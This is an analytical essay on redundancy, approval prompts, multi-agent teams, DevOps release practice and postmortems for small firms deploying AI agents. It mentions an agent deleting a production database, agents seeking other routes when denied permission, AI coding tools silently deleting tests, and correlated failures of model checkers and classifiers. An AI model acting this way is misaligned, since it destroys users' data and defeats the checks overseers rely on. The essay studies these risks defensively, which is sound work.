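In engineering, a part is redundant if something else can do its work when it fails. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) traces the idea to the mathematician John von Neumann, who wanted to build a working computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. In 1956 von Neumann proposed feeding the same data to several identical machines and accepting the majority answer, which could make the system more reliable than any of its parts. *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (Acquisition Talk, 2022) quotes a later, stronger claim that enough redundancy gives a system "any arbitrarily high reliability".

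The calculation behind this claim assumes independence, meaning that one part failing makes another no more or less likely to fail. If two independent checks each miss 1% of an agent's dangerous actions, both will miss 1% of 1% of them, or one in 10,000.

A common-cause failure is one in which a single event or flaw defeats several parts at once. If a tenth of each check's misses come from a shared cause, the share that gets past both is

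0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.00108, or 0.108%.

That is about eleven times worse than with independent checks. The figures are only illustrative, but they show why adding similar checks achieves little. A third check with the same shared cause of failure would nearly eliminate the cases where all the checks fail by coincidence, but the 0.1% from the shared cause would remain.

The European rocket Ariane 5 had two identical guidance computers. On its first flight, in 1996, one shut down after producing a number too large for it to handle, and the other did the same milliseconds later.

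### One model checking another

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American nuclear sites came under pressure to hire more guards. Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could make the sites less secure. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces his three reasons. Extra parts can introduce a common cause of failure, people can do less because they expect others to act, and an organization can take more risks because it feels protected.

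Sagan illustrates common causes with jet engines, and Downer gives a version with simpler numbers, in which a plane can fly on one engine. Each engine fails on one flight in ten, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the plane. A plane with two engines would be lost on about 2.8% of flights, and one with four engines on about 3.9%, because more engines can explode. A reviewing agent with its own token for the production database is like an extra engine, since it can delete the data too.

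A reviewing agent with no such powers may still share the first agent's blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with one-third of the time if they had guessed at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even from different companies. When one model graded another, it tended to accept wrong answers that it would also have given.

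Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related. On the main test, all nine were wrong about 51 of 1,000 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number was less than one. A panel of *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r* carries about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges with equally correlated errors could never raise that number above 2.6. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower correlation of 0.21, which made ten judges equivalent to about 3.5.

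In the earlier example, where the two checks shared a tenth of their misses, the correlation was only about 0.1. If it were 0.39 instead, about 0.4% of dangerous actions would get past both checks, 40 times the rate for independent checks. But Kohli's judges disagreed with the human majority on about a third of the pairs, many of which also divided people, so the correlation could be quite different for checks that rarely err. Even a 0.4% miss rate is much better than the 1% for a single check, so a second model is worth having if it is cheap to run, as long as nobody counts it as independent.

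The information the second model receives also matters. A second model reading the PocketOS agent's conversation would have received the same misleading "staging" label, whichever company had trained it.

### People who click "approve"

Sagan points out that people, unlike spare machine parts, are aware of each other. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which more than 100 people reviewed before it crashed, apparently because switches had been installed upside down. He suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the problem. The person approving an agent's commands is in a similar position, since a capable model has already proposed each command as a sensible next step.

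Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Most of these commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Stronger evidence comes from an Anthropic test, described by the software vendor Hyrax, in which human testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They did worse the more prompts they had already answered. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

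If the testers' misses and the classifier's were independent, using both would have cut the share that got through from 11% to about 9.5%. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was arguing for automatic approval, but independent studies also found problems with user review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that inadequate user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of them the user had switched approvals off or allowed everything, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For instance, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` doesn't show what the script will do. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when short of time.

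People seem to read plans more carefully than individual commands. According to Hyrax, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes. A founder with ten minutes might therefore do better to review one plan than 30 commands. However, a plan approved in advance won't include a deletion the agent decides on halfway through.

How much people slacken when guards are added is an open question. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) replied to Sagan that his conclusion depended on the numbers he assumed. In Sagan's example, a lone guard is 75% effective and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. If each added guard instead lowers the others' effectiveness by 5% of its current value, the force soon approaches 100% effectiveness. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a guarded site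 and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses, but a simulation can't show how strong the effects are in practice.

Bunn recommended using exercises with mock attackers to test whether extra checks improve safety. A startup can do much the same by slipping a harmless command that looks dangerous into the approval queue once a month and seeing whether anyone stops it.

### Teams of agents

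Agents can also leave problems to each other. Psychologists call it diffusion of responsibility when people in a group each do less about a problem because others could deal with it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens in teams made up entirely of AI agents.

In their main experiment, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both, so the agents had to choose how far to sacrifice one for the other. Either a single agent did all the work, or a team did, with a manager agent dividing it among eight coding agents that couldn't message one another. The researchers ran each arrangement about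 30 times with each of five Claude models.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, but only 5 and 1 for the remaining two. Capability did not consistently predict the size of the gap. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap.

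Adding reviewers did not reliably help. The researchers tried giving each coder its own reviewer, having coders review each other, and having the manager review everything. They tested each arrangement with and without instructions to look for safety problems. This is the closest available test of whether extra checks by similar agents make a system safer, and the result favours normal accident theory.

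Two other changes worked better. In one, the manager put one coder in charge of the whole program's safety, with authority to change any file. In the other, the manager wrote a safety specification and shared it with every coder before dividing up the work. The table shows the average gain over an ordinary team, in percentage points. The sepsis column measures cases caught and the news column measures misinformation avoided, so the sizes of the gains can't be compared between columns.

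| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Named safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |

To find out why, the researchers had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Differences in these three behaviors accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap between teams and single agents. That suggests the teams did worse mostly because no agent took on the job of checking the whole program. However, the researchers didn't assign these behaviors at random, so the 84% doesn't prove that they caused the gap. In the news task the figure was 16%, which could have been chance.

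The study covers only Claude models, and its tasks force a conflict between safety and cost that many jobs don't have, but a startup can still use its results. A single agent did better than an ordinary team of agents on both tasks, so a firm that doesn't need a team can avoid the problem by using one agent. A firm that does need a team can name a safety lead and write a specification in a few paragraphs of instructions. But the lead runs on the same model as the rest of the team, so it can make up for what they neglect and still miss the errors they share.

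### Taking more risk because a backup exists

Sagan's example of overconfidence is the space shuttle Challenger. Each joint in its booster rockets had two rubber seals, called O-rings, in case one leaked. The night before the launch in January 1986, managers at the company that made the boosters first supported a delay because of the cold. They changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second seal, but the cold had stiffened both seals.

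Anthropic describes something similar as a benefit in its announcement of automatic approval. It reports that the classifier lets Claude work unattended for longer, and that business customers who adopted it submit about 25% more code changes. If a check halves the risk of each action, but the firm then lets its agent take three times as many actions, the total risk rises by half. The firm may be right to accept that for three times the work, but it shouldn't describe itself as safer.

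Backups can have the same effect. A founder who sees backups listed in a dashboard has a reason to let an agent closer to live data. PocketOS's visible backups disappeared along with the data they were meant to protect, a clear example of a common-cause failure. It is unknown whether they had also made Crane less cautious, since he didn't say.

Norman adds, as Sagan did not, that when a safety measure gets in the way of the work, the most dedicated workers are the ones who bypass it, for instance by propping open a locked door with a waste basket. Users did much the same when they turned off approvals because they faced hundreds of prompts in a session.

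### Checks that differ in kind

Defenders of high-reliability theory can reply that its researchers never recommended adding copies of the same check. *Social Redundancy in Cross-Collaboration* explains their distinction between duplication, where two units do the same job, and overlap, where their jobs partly coincide. Aircraft carriers had too little space for much duplication. Remembered Sky's *Part 3* quotes an account of crews relying instead on many people with different jobs listening to several channels at once, so that somebody would notice anything out of place.

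Downer describes a stronger form, in which the checks use different information. For example, US Navy navigators determine a ship's position by satellite and also by its bearing to landmarks, so a fault in the satellite receiver doesn't affect the landmark bearings. Downer reports experiments in which differently designed backups were safer than identical ones, although not as safe as truly independent ones would have been.

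An agent and its checker may make the same mistakes even if they are different types of AI. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with models built for making decisions and found that their errors were still correlated. A permission check is different in a more useful way, because a plausible but mistaken reason for deleting a database has no effect on it.

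Leveson and colleagues think the two theories partly address different problems. The carriers' redundancy guarded against individual, random failures in a loosely coupled system, where redundancy works. Perrow was worried about design errors, which it doesn't prevent. Leveson and colleagues rank redundancy among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. They prefer removing the hazard or decoupling the parts, as a firm does when it keeps production tokens off the agent's machine.

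### What a team of five can afford

A team of five can't pay someone to watch its agents, but it can afford several checks that don't depend on anyone's judgment when the agent acts.

| Check | Still works when | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow credentials | The agent guesses wrong and nobody is watching | The agent can read a broader token somewhere else |
| Backups with another supplier | The main supplier deletes everything | The agent can reach the backup account, or the copies turn out to be unusable |
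| Delayed deletion | The agent had permission to delete | Nobody notices in time, or the agent overwrites data instead of deleting it |

At the rates estimated earlier, reviewing tokens and practising restores would take 0.8% of a five-person team's time. Copying the database to another supplier every night might take a day or two to set up. Delayed deletion takes no extra work where the supplier offers it, as Railway now does. Otherwise, the team can let the agent mark records for deletion and have a separate program remove them a week later.

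Each check has gaps that another covers. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another route when a user denies them permission, so a narrow token is of little use if there is a broad one in the next folder. With Railway's 48-hour delay, a deletion on Friday evening becomes permanent before anyone is back at work on Monday, but the copy at the other supplier would survive. Backups can also fail without anyone noticing, since nobody uses them until something goes wrong, so the check includes a monthly restore.

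The team could also run the agent in a sandbox, a part of the machine where it can act freely but can't reach anything outside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that approving actions automatically inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. With fewer prompts, people may read the ones that remain. The sandbox has to be set up correctly, though. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the approach "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. For a team of five, that upkeep could be more work than the other three checks together.

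In a team this small, one person will probably set up every check, which makes that person a common cause of failure. Downer describes an airliner on which several engines failed during the same flight after the same mechanics had serviced all three and left the same seals out of each. Similarly, a founder who wrongly believes that a token is harmless could leave it beside the password for the backup account. To guard against this, a second person could spend an afternoon at the agent's machine, with only the files and tokens the agent can reach, trying to destroy a test copy of the database and every backup of it.

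## Shipping fast and learning by trial and error

A team can learn from a disaster without having one by trying to destroy a test copy of its own database. Software companies learn mostly by releasing changes to the real product, seeing what breaks and fixing it. The organizations that high-reliability theory is based on couldn't work that way because for them, in a phrase quoted in *Organizing for Reliability*, "the first error was the last trial". The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in 1988 that trial and error is usually the best way to manage risk, but the Berkeley researchers were reluctant to adopt his view.

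In DevOps, the people who write software also run it. They deliberately rely on trial and error, releasing small changes often through automated checks. Advocates say these small, reversible releases are both faster and safer than large, rare ones. If that is also true of agents, a startup's speed need not conflict with safety.

### How a small release limits the damage

Gene Kim, who co-wrote *The DevOps Handbook*, recalls in his foreword to DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) that releases were once so dangerous that companies made them only once a year. Each release could involve hundreds of manual steps and contained a year's worth of changes, any of which might have been the cause when something broke. A DevOps team instead releases a few changes at a time.

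1. An engineer makes a small change that works without any other unfinished change.
2. Automated tests run on it, and a failed test stops the release.
3. The new version handles a small share of users' requests while the old version handles the rest. Engineers call this a canary release, after the birds that miners used to detect gas.
4. Monitoring software compares the two versions' error rates and response times.
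5. If the new version does worse, the team rolls back, which means returning everyone to the old version. Otherwise the new version's share grows until it handles everything.

Google's *Canarying Releases* gives an example in which a faulty version fails 20% of the requests it receives. Sending it only 5% of requests, instead of releasing it to everyone at once, cuts the overall failure rate from 20% to 1%, and the team still learns about the fault. Most of Google's incidents have followed a new version of a program or a change to its settings, so catching bad releases early prevents many problems.

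Rolling back a release has to be easy, and people have to feel free to do it. Hilton (2017) explains in *Reliable releases and rollbacks* that Google assumes any release may contain a bug, and a team that suspects one rolls back first and investigates afterwards. Nobody treats a request to roll back as an attack on the engineer who wrote the code. Hilton advises against rushing out a fix instead, because people under that pressure often make things worse, and suggests that a team that hasn't rolled back for a few weeks should do so for practice. This is close to what Reason meant by a just culture, and a ten-person company could adopt it immediately.

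Canary releases are harder for a small firm because they need enough traffic to reveal a fault. Suppose a bug affects one request in 1,000 and the product handles 10,000 requests a day. A canary that receives 5% of them handles 500 a day, so the bug has only a 39% chance of appearing at all on the first day. This is less of a problem for larger companies. *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, by Dauginis and Chen, reports that CloudKitchens, which runs kitchens for delivery restaurants, puts over 80% of its service releases through a canary, and predicts that such checks will matter more as AI writes more of the code.

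### A budget for failure

Somebody still has to decide how much failure is acceptable. Google's *Embracing Risk* describes a method for this called an error budget. The company sets a target for how much of the time a service should work, and the budget is whatever remains. A target of 99.9% over 30 days allows

30 × 24 × 60 × 0.001 = 43.2 minutes of failure.

Developers can keep releasing new features while some of the budget remains. Once they have used it up, they release only urgent fixes until the service has earned back some of the budget or a new month begins, according to Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services*. This gives developers their own reason to test carefully, since a bad release could delay their next one.

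An error budget suits a startup in some ways. It takes an afternoon to set up, and the founder agrees to the limit before anyone is arguing about a deadline. The limit can also vary with priorities. When Google bought YouTube in 2006, it gave the site a lower reliability target than its business products because YouTube needed to add features quickly. But Google notes that the method works only if the engineers responsible for reliability can stop a launch, and in a firm of ten the founder can usually overrule them. Google also lets a team that is struggling to launch features loosen its target, and a founder in a bad quarter will find that option attractive, as normal accident theory would predict.

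For an agent startup, the bigger problem is that the error budget measures reliability, not safety. A monitor at Railway would probably have counted the deletion of PocketOS's volume as a success. A monitor that checked only whether PocketOS's service responded would have shown nothing wrong for most of the two days when the company's records were missing. Counting failed requests instead of minutes of downtime, as Google often does, doesn't help much. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day can fail ten times and still meet a 99.9% target, and a deleted database counts the same as a page that didn't load.

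Google treats some failures as too serious for an error budget. In its example of a contact management app, engineers can fix profile pictures that sometimes fail to appear while the service keeps running. But Google considers it appropriate to take the whole service down if one user can see another's private contacts. An agent startup could apply the same rule by switching its agent off after a single irreversible mistake, however much of the month's error budget was left.

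### What the DORA surveys found

DORA, part of Google Cloud, has the most widely used evidence on whether fast teams are also stable. It measures speed, which it calls throughput, by how long a finished change takes to reach users, how often a team releases, and how quickly the team recovers from a failed release. It measures instability by the share of releases that need immediate repair and the share made only to fix a fault users have run into.

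Over more than a decade of surveys, DORA has reported that speed and stability go together, and that teams with what Westrum called a generative culture tend to do better at both. In 2025 it surveyed 4,867 people and sorted them into seven groups using eight measures, including throughput, instability and burnout. Two of the groups, which together made up about 40% of respondents, combined good throughput with low instability. DORA concludes that the trade-off between speed and stability is a "myth".

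This goes further than the data. The two groups show that a team can be both fast and stable, but not that releasing faster makes a team more stable. Good automated tests could produce both speed and stability. A further 15% of respondents were in a group that released slowly, had stable systems and reported little burnout, so releasing slowly isn't a sign of failure. DORA also cites another group as a warning against speed without stability, but describes that group as releasing slowly. A startup that releases 20 times a day and skips the tests, as some of those that Giardino and colleagues interviewed seem to have done, lacks the checks that are supposed to make that speed safe.

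The answers also suggest that many teams are less stable than DevOps assumes. About 38% of respondents said more than 16% of their changes fail. Only 21% said they usually restore service within an hour, so for most of the others a single complete outage would use up all the downtime that a 99.9% availability target allows in a month.

DORA's findings on AI fit the theory less well. In 2024 it estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% higher instability. In 2025 greater AI adoption was associated with higher throughput, but still with higher instability. DORA also found no sign that AI adoption reduced the harm instability does to products or weakened the link between instability and burnout, as it might if AI helped teams fix their faults quickly.

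The following year, DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) described the extra instability as a temporary cost of learning to use AI. It bases this on how organizations have adopted earlier technologies and on the 2025 survey. But two yearly surveys that both found higher instability are not much evidence that the problem is going away. DORA calls the report's calculations high-uncertainty estimates meant to start a conversation. Google also sells AI coding tools, so it has an interest in companies continuing to use them.

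In the report's worked example, AI raises a company's releases from 50 to 56 a year and the share that fail from 5% to 6%. Each failure takes four hours to fix and each hour costs $100,000. The yearly cost of failures is then

before AI: 50 × 0.05 × 4 × $100,000 = $1,000,000
with AI: 56 × 0.06 × 4 × $100,000 = $1,344,000

The additional $344,000 is small compared with the $11.6 million of value that DORA's hypothetical company, with 500 technical staff, gets from AI in a year. But the formula assumes that a failure costs a set amount per hour until somebody fixes it and nothing after that, so it can't account for a failure that nobody can fix.

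### How far to trust the surveys

DORA's figures are people's estimates of their own team's performance, and people can badly misjudge how AI affects their work. DORA cites a study by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in which AI tools slowed developers down by 19% while the developers believed the tools had made them 20% more efficient. DORA also recruits many respondents through blog posts, emails and social media, which probably attract people who already like DevOps. It uses a paid panel to fill some of the gaps.

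The link between AI and instability is a correlation. DORA tries to compare people with similar traits, working conditions and processes. It also publishes diagrams of its causal assumptions so that others can dispute them. This is better than what most industry surveys do, but the comparison can adjust only for causes that DORA measured. For example, companies in a hurry may both adopt AI faster and test less.

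DORA's main estimates of AI's effects pool organizations of all sizes, so the effects at a ten-person startup could be quite different. The largest group of respondents, 22%, worked at organizations with more than 10,000 employees, and the typical product was eight years old. A small firm might recover faster from a faulty change if the person who wrote it is available, or more slowly if that person is away.

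In mid-2025, 61% of respondents to the DORA survey had never let an AI agent work without direct oversight, so the survey mainly measured what happens when people release code that AI helped to write. A startup that sells agents also has to worry about what those agents do once they are running.

Logs of developers' work would avoid the problem of self-reporting. Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* describes the company's own analysis of data from more than 10,000 developers. Using AI assistants was associated with 21% more completed tasks and 98% more merged code changes, but with no improvement in companies' overall software delivery. This conflicts with DORA's finding of higher throughput. Faros sells software for measuring engineering teams, so its figures need to be checked against independent data before they can be relied on.

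### Where agents break the argument

Learning by trial and error works when errors are small, quickly visible and reversible. If a button on a website is misplaced, a customer notices within the hour, the team restores the old version, and the worst outcome is some annoyance. AI agents can make errors that are serious, slow to be noticed and impossible to undo.

A canary release limits how many customers get a bad version, but not how much it can harm each of them. If a startup has 40 customers and tries a new version of its agent on two, those two could still lose everything the agent can reach. If the agent holds a token for a database that all 40 share, a bad version could harm the other 38 too.

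Monitoring is good at spotting requests that fail or take too long. But when an agent pays the wrong supplier, the payment still goes through, so the error may stay hidden until someone checks the accounts at the end of the month, and the agent could have repeated it a hundred times by then.

Rolling back a release restores the old program but doesn't undo what the new one did. Ordinary software has this problem too when a release changes a database. Suppose a team adds a column that a new version needs, then discovers a bug in that version. If they roll back, the old version has to run on a database that nobody has tested it with. Hilton recommends first releasing a version that can handle the changed database but has no new features, then changing the database, and only then releasing the features. The team can then return to the previous version at any point without touching the database.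 This planning makes a risky database change reversible, but it can't recall an email that an agent has already sent.

Sometimes there is no release to roll back. PocketOS's agent deleted the database during a routine job, not because of a new version of the product. If a startup rents its model, its agent may also behave differently after the supplier updates the model, even though the startup has changed nothing. A change that looks tiny to a DevOps team, such as one word in the agent's instructions, could affect every action the agent takes.

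Agents can also weaken the checks on their work. Kim mentions AI coding tools silently deleting tests, which would let a faulty change pass. He recommends faster feedback, arguing that the people controlling the work must speed up with it. He compares a programmer using AI to someone who has only ever walked and now has to drive at 50 miles an hour. Faster feedback is sensible advice for writing code, but it would not have saved PocketOS's data, which a single request deleted.

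### Ten thousand actions a day

Some invented numbers show how much reversibility matters. Suppose a startup's agent takes 10,000 actions a day, and one action in a million does serious harm that nobody can undo. The expected number of losses a year is

10,000 × 365 × 0.000001 = 3.65.

Even if its agent avoids such harm 99.9999% of the time, this firm has a 97% chance of at least one serious loss in any year. Rolling back the code doesn't recover the losses, and it prevents later ones only if a recent code change was the cause.

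A canary release is little help with harm this rare. A new version that handles 5% of the work takes 500 actions a day, so on average it would run for about five and a half years before doing something irreversible. Counting losses is also a slow way to learn. If the firm rewrites the agent's instructions and has only two losses the following year, that is weak evidence that the rewrite worked, because there would be a 29% chance of two or fewer losses even if nothing had improved.

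Now suppose the firm delays these actions, or keeps a way to undo them, for long enough that people catch and reverse 95% of the harmful ones. The expected number of losses falls to

3.65 × 0.05 = 0.18 a year,

or about one every five and a half years. The agent makes just as many mistakes as before. But the firm now gets three or four near misses a year that it can study without a customer paying for them, so the delay makes trial and error possible again.

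The result depends heavily on people catching 95% of the harmful actions. If they catch only half, 1.8 losses a year remain, and the catch rate could easily fall that low when a delay expires over a weekend. If the firm grows and its agent takes ten times as many actions, there are also 1.8 losses a year, even if people still catch 95% of the harmful ones. A founder who set the delay when the firm had five customers would need to reconsider it at 50.

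### Which actions suit fast release

A firm can use trial and error for some of an agent's actions and not for others.

| Action | Is an error small? | Does someone notice quickly? | Can the firm undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft an email for a person to approve | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Edit a file that has saved versions | Usually | Usually | Yes |
| Match invoices to payments | Usually | By the end of the month | Yes |
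| Pay an invoice | It depends on the amount | Often not | Only before the money leaves |
| Email a customer's data | No | Often not | No |
| Delete a live database | No | Yes | Only with a delay or a separate backup |

Fast release suits the first two, where the firm can learn most of what it needs from mistakes. It also suits matching invoices if someone checks a sample each week so errors don't pile up. Payments and deletions are suitable only once the firm adds a delay, a limit on amounts or a backup the agent can't reach. Sending data outside the firm is the hardest case, since a delay helps only if someone reads the message before it goes out.

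How fast a firm can safely release a change to its agent depends more on the worst thing the agent could do with its existing permissions than on the size of the change. A firm can change an agent's instructions five times a day if the agent only writes drafts. If the agent can move money, a second person should review the same edit, and the firm should test it on old invoices before releasing it.

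Startups should give agents new permissions more slowly than they ship new code. Before letting an agent make payments, a firm could have it list the payments it would have made and compare them with what people paid. A month of this would reveal common mistakes, but probably not rare ones. At 10,000 actions a day, a one-in-a-million error has only a 26% chance of appearing in 30 days, so a month without errors is not a reason to stop delaying new permissions.

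The three founders whose customer wants overnight payments could let the agent prepare the payments overnight and have the bank send them at ten in the morning. One founder would then have an hour that morning to check the largest payments and any to a new supplier.

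## What postmortems teach a small company

Suppose one of the three founders uses that hour to check the payments and finds one to the wrong supplier. Stopping it takes a minute, but finding out why the agent prepared it takes longer. Until somebody does, the firm has avoided a loss without learning anything. According to high-reliability theory, organizations learn from accidents and near misses, but Sagan gave reasons why they often don't. Software companies rely mainly on the postmortem, a written review of what went wrong and what to change.

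### Blameless postmortems

In 2012 John Allspaw, an engineer who became chief technology officer of the online marketplace Etsy, explained on the company's engineering blog how it handled mistakes (his own blog, Kitchen Soap, carries a copy titled *Learning from Failure at Etsy*). The traditional response to an error, he wrote, is to fire the person responsible, keep them away from anything dangerous or send them for more training. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker calls the thinking behind this the "Bad Apple Theory", the belief that a company can get rid of errors by getting rid of careless people.

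Allspaw objected to punishing engineers because those who expect punishment leave out details, so managers know less about how people actually work. The hazard remains, and eventually someone else runs into it. At Etsy, engineers instead gave a full account of what they did, saw and assumed, without fear of punishment. Allspaw reasoned that an engineer's action must have made sense to them at the time, so the review had to find out why.

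This approach draws on Dekker's work on just culture. Code for America's *From Accident to Investment* calls it forward-looking accountability. Engineers who make a mistake are expected to explain it and help with the repair, and Allspaw found that most were glad to do both. Reason's version of just culture also requires everyone to know which acts the organization will still punish. Allspaw thought managers couldn't decide which acts those are by themselves and should rely on the people who do the work.

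Google's *Postmortem Culture* turns these ideas into a written procedure. Teams decide beforehand which events require a postmortem, such as any data loss or a failure that monitoring missed. Senior engineers review the draft, and the team then shares it as widely as is useful. Google also rewards candour. One engineer's release took down a critical service for four minutes, and he rolled it back at once. He received two bonuses from colleagues and applause from an audience of thousands.

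Google says this culture has given it fewer outages and, in a later chapter with the same title, that blamelessness makes systems more reliable. Both claims rest on its own experience, without a comparison to similar companies that do assign blame. At British Airways, reports trebled after the airline promised not to punish people for them. That is better evidence that blamelessness brings out information, but it doesn't show whether companies then use the information.

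### What a good one contains

Conf42 (2022), a set of conference slides, reproduces the top of Google's sample postmortem, in which a Shakespeare search service fails for 66 minutes after somebody discovers a new sonnet. The excerpt gives the date, authors, status, summary, impact and root causes. One page could be enough for a small company. The example below covers an invented accident in which the three founders' agent pays a supplier twice.

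| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Impact | A supplier received $4,200 twice and returned the second payment three days later. |
| Timeline | The agent prepared the payment at 1:10, the bank sent it at 10:00 and the supplier phoned at 15:30. |
| Detection | The supplier noticed. The morning check covers only large payments and new suppliers. |
| Conditions | The supplier sent the invoice twice, numbered "0218" and "218", and the agent treated these as two invoices. |
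| Why it made sense | The founder on duty checked everything on the agreed list. |
| Luck | The supplier was honest. |
| Repair | Hold any second payment of the same amount to the same supplier within 30 days. One founder will add this by Friday and test it with both invoices. |

The table includes a row on luck because the firm could have lost the whole $4,200 under the same conditions. The repair has an owner, a date and a test, unlike an instruction to "check payments more carefully." The founder on duty had already done what the firm asked.

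Etsy's *Blameless problem solving* describes the postmortem as a meeting in which employees build the timeline together. The STELLA report (2017) helps explain why a meeting is useful. It came out of a workshop where engineers from Etsy, IBM and the stock exchange IEX reviewed their own outages with researchers. People see running software only through screens, logs and graphs, and each person builds a mental picture of the system from the part they work on. These pictures are incomplete, differ between colleagues, and go out of date as the system changes. An outage often shows where one of them was wrong, as when Crane learned that his token for web domains could delete a database.

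In a two-person company, only two people can compare their understanding of how the system works. If agents wrote most of the code, there may be parts of the system that neither of them understands.

If a ten-person firm writes six postmortems a year and two people spend half a day on each, the total is 48 hours, or about 0.3% of the firm's working time, not counting the repairs, which take longer.

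### What happens to the lessons

Wikimedia, the organization behind Wikipedia, publishes its incident reports and does its engineering work in the open, so outsiders can follow what happens after a postmortem. Pope and Sillito (2026) traced 477 reports from 2015 to 2024, which proposed 1,362 changes, or action items. Of these, 411 (30%) had no link to tracked work. Engineers may have done some of them anyway, but readers can't tell from the reports.

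The researchers then compared 810 tasks that came from incident reports with 492 randomly chosen others.

| | Tasks from incidents | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 72.6% | 61.6% |
| Abandoned | 10.9% | 19.9% |
| Median time to close | 68 days | 29 days |
| Slowest quarter took at least | 447 days | 133 days |

Engineers close many ordinary tasks as duplicates or as invalid, which makes the gap in completion rates look larger than it is. Excluding tasks closed for those reasons, they completed about 75% of the incident tasks and 71% of the others. Incident reports therefore did lead to real work, which counts in favour of high-reliability theory. But if the tracked action items were completed at about the same rate as the incident tasks, only about half of the actions the reports proposed have a recorded completion (0.70 × 0.726 = 0.51).

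The delays are harder to excuse. Incident tasks got higher priority, but priority had no measurable relation to how long a task stayed open. The exception was the 4% that ended up marked "Unbreak Now!", which had a median of 12 hours. Many of the changes were small. More than half went into one collection of server settings, where the median change was six lines. Code reviews, in which colleagues check a change before it goes in, took a median of 16 hours for incident work and 16 minutes for other work. (The paper calls this ten times as long, but its own figures make it 60.)

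Pope and Sillito read 33 tasks, chosen mostly because they were slow for their priority, to find out what had delayed them. In some, engineers had done the urgent part and left the rest. Others needed a long investigation or an expert who wasn't available, or were put off for other work. Several were forgotten in the backlog, some because nobody clearly owned them. A firm of ten can fix unclear ownership by writing a name beside each task, but it will have more trouble with competing work because it has fewer people to spare.

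The study doesn't show whether the changes prevented later incidents, or even whether all of them reached the live system. It covers one large organization, and a startup may make repairs much faster when the person who proposes them can also make them.

In an earlier study, *Learning From Lessons Learned*, Sillito and Pope (2024) analysed 13 public incident reports and interviewed seven practitioners. The reports listed 50 lessons, 29 of which came with a planned action. Interviewees described lessons as negotiated, so a different group of people might have reached different conclusions. One had seen repairs cause new incidents, as normal accident theory would predict. The researchers found little formal comparison across incidents, but one manager who had her engineers reread a series of reports found that differences between their test and live systems were a common problem.

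Sillito and Pope also describe a team at a large technology company that recorded the lesson "configuration is code" after an outage affecting millions of users. Over lunch, the engineers argued about what the lesson meant and designed a tool to apply it across the company, but five years later nobody had started building it.

*Learning From Software Failures* (Anandayuvaraj, Lund and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with ten engineers at a national space research center and five people at other organizations where failures have serious consequences. None of the ten engineers described a formal process for learning from failures, and all had seen the same kinds of failure recur. The researchers had expected better of the center, where software errors can endanger a mission. Everyone there relied on one senior engineer's memory. He told the researchers that a distressed project manager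 had phoned because a satellite wouldn't start, and that he recognised the failure at once because somebody had fixed it three months earlier.

The center had places to record lessons, but its wiki was hard to search, and people left their notes in meeting minutes, code reviews and chat channels. Only the senior engineer mentioned a questionnaire for reflecting on failures, and he admitted that people don't use it. All ten interviewees said they lacked time, though one called that a "bad excuse", since learning would save time.

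This fits poorly with high-reliability theory but doesn't refute it. The researchers classed the center as a high-reliability organization because of the work it does, the loose use of the label that Bourrier criticized. Two of the ten interviewees were also co-authors, though they took no part in coding the data. Still, if engineers who write flight software can't find time to record their lessons, a startup is unlikely to record its own without a deliberate routine.

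### Sagan's three obstacles

In *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan argued that accidents often have ambiguous causes, so people can draw the lesson that suits them. He also argued that people who write accident reports have blame and reputations to consider, and that secrecy keeps lessons from others who need them.

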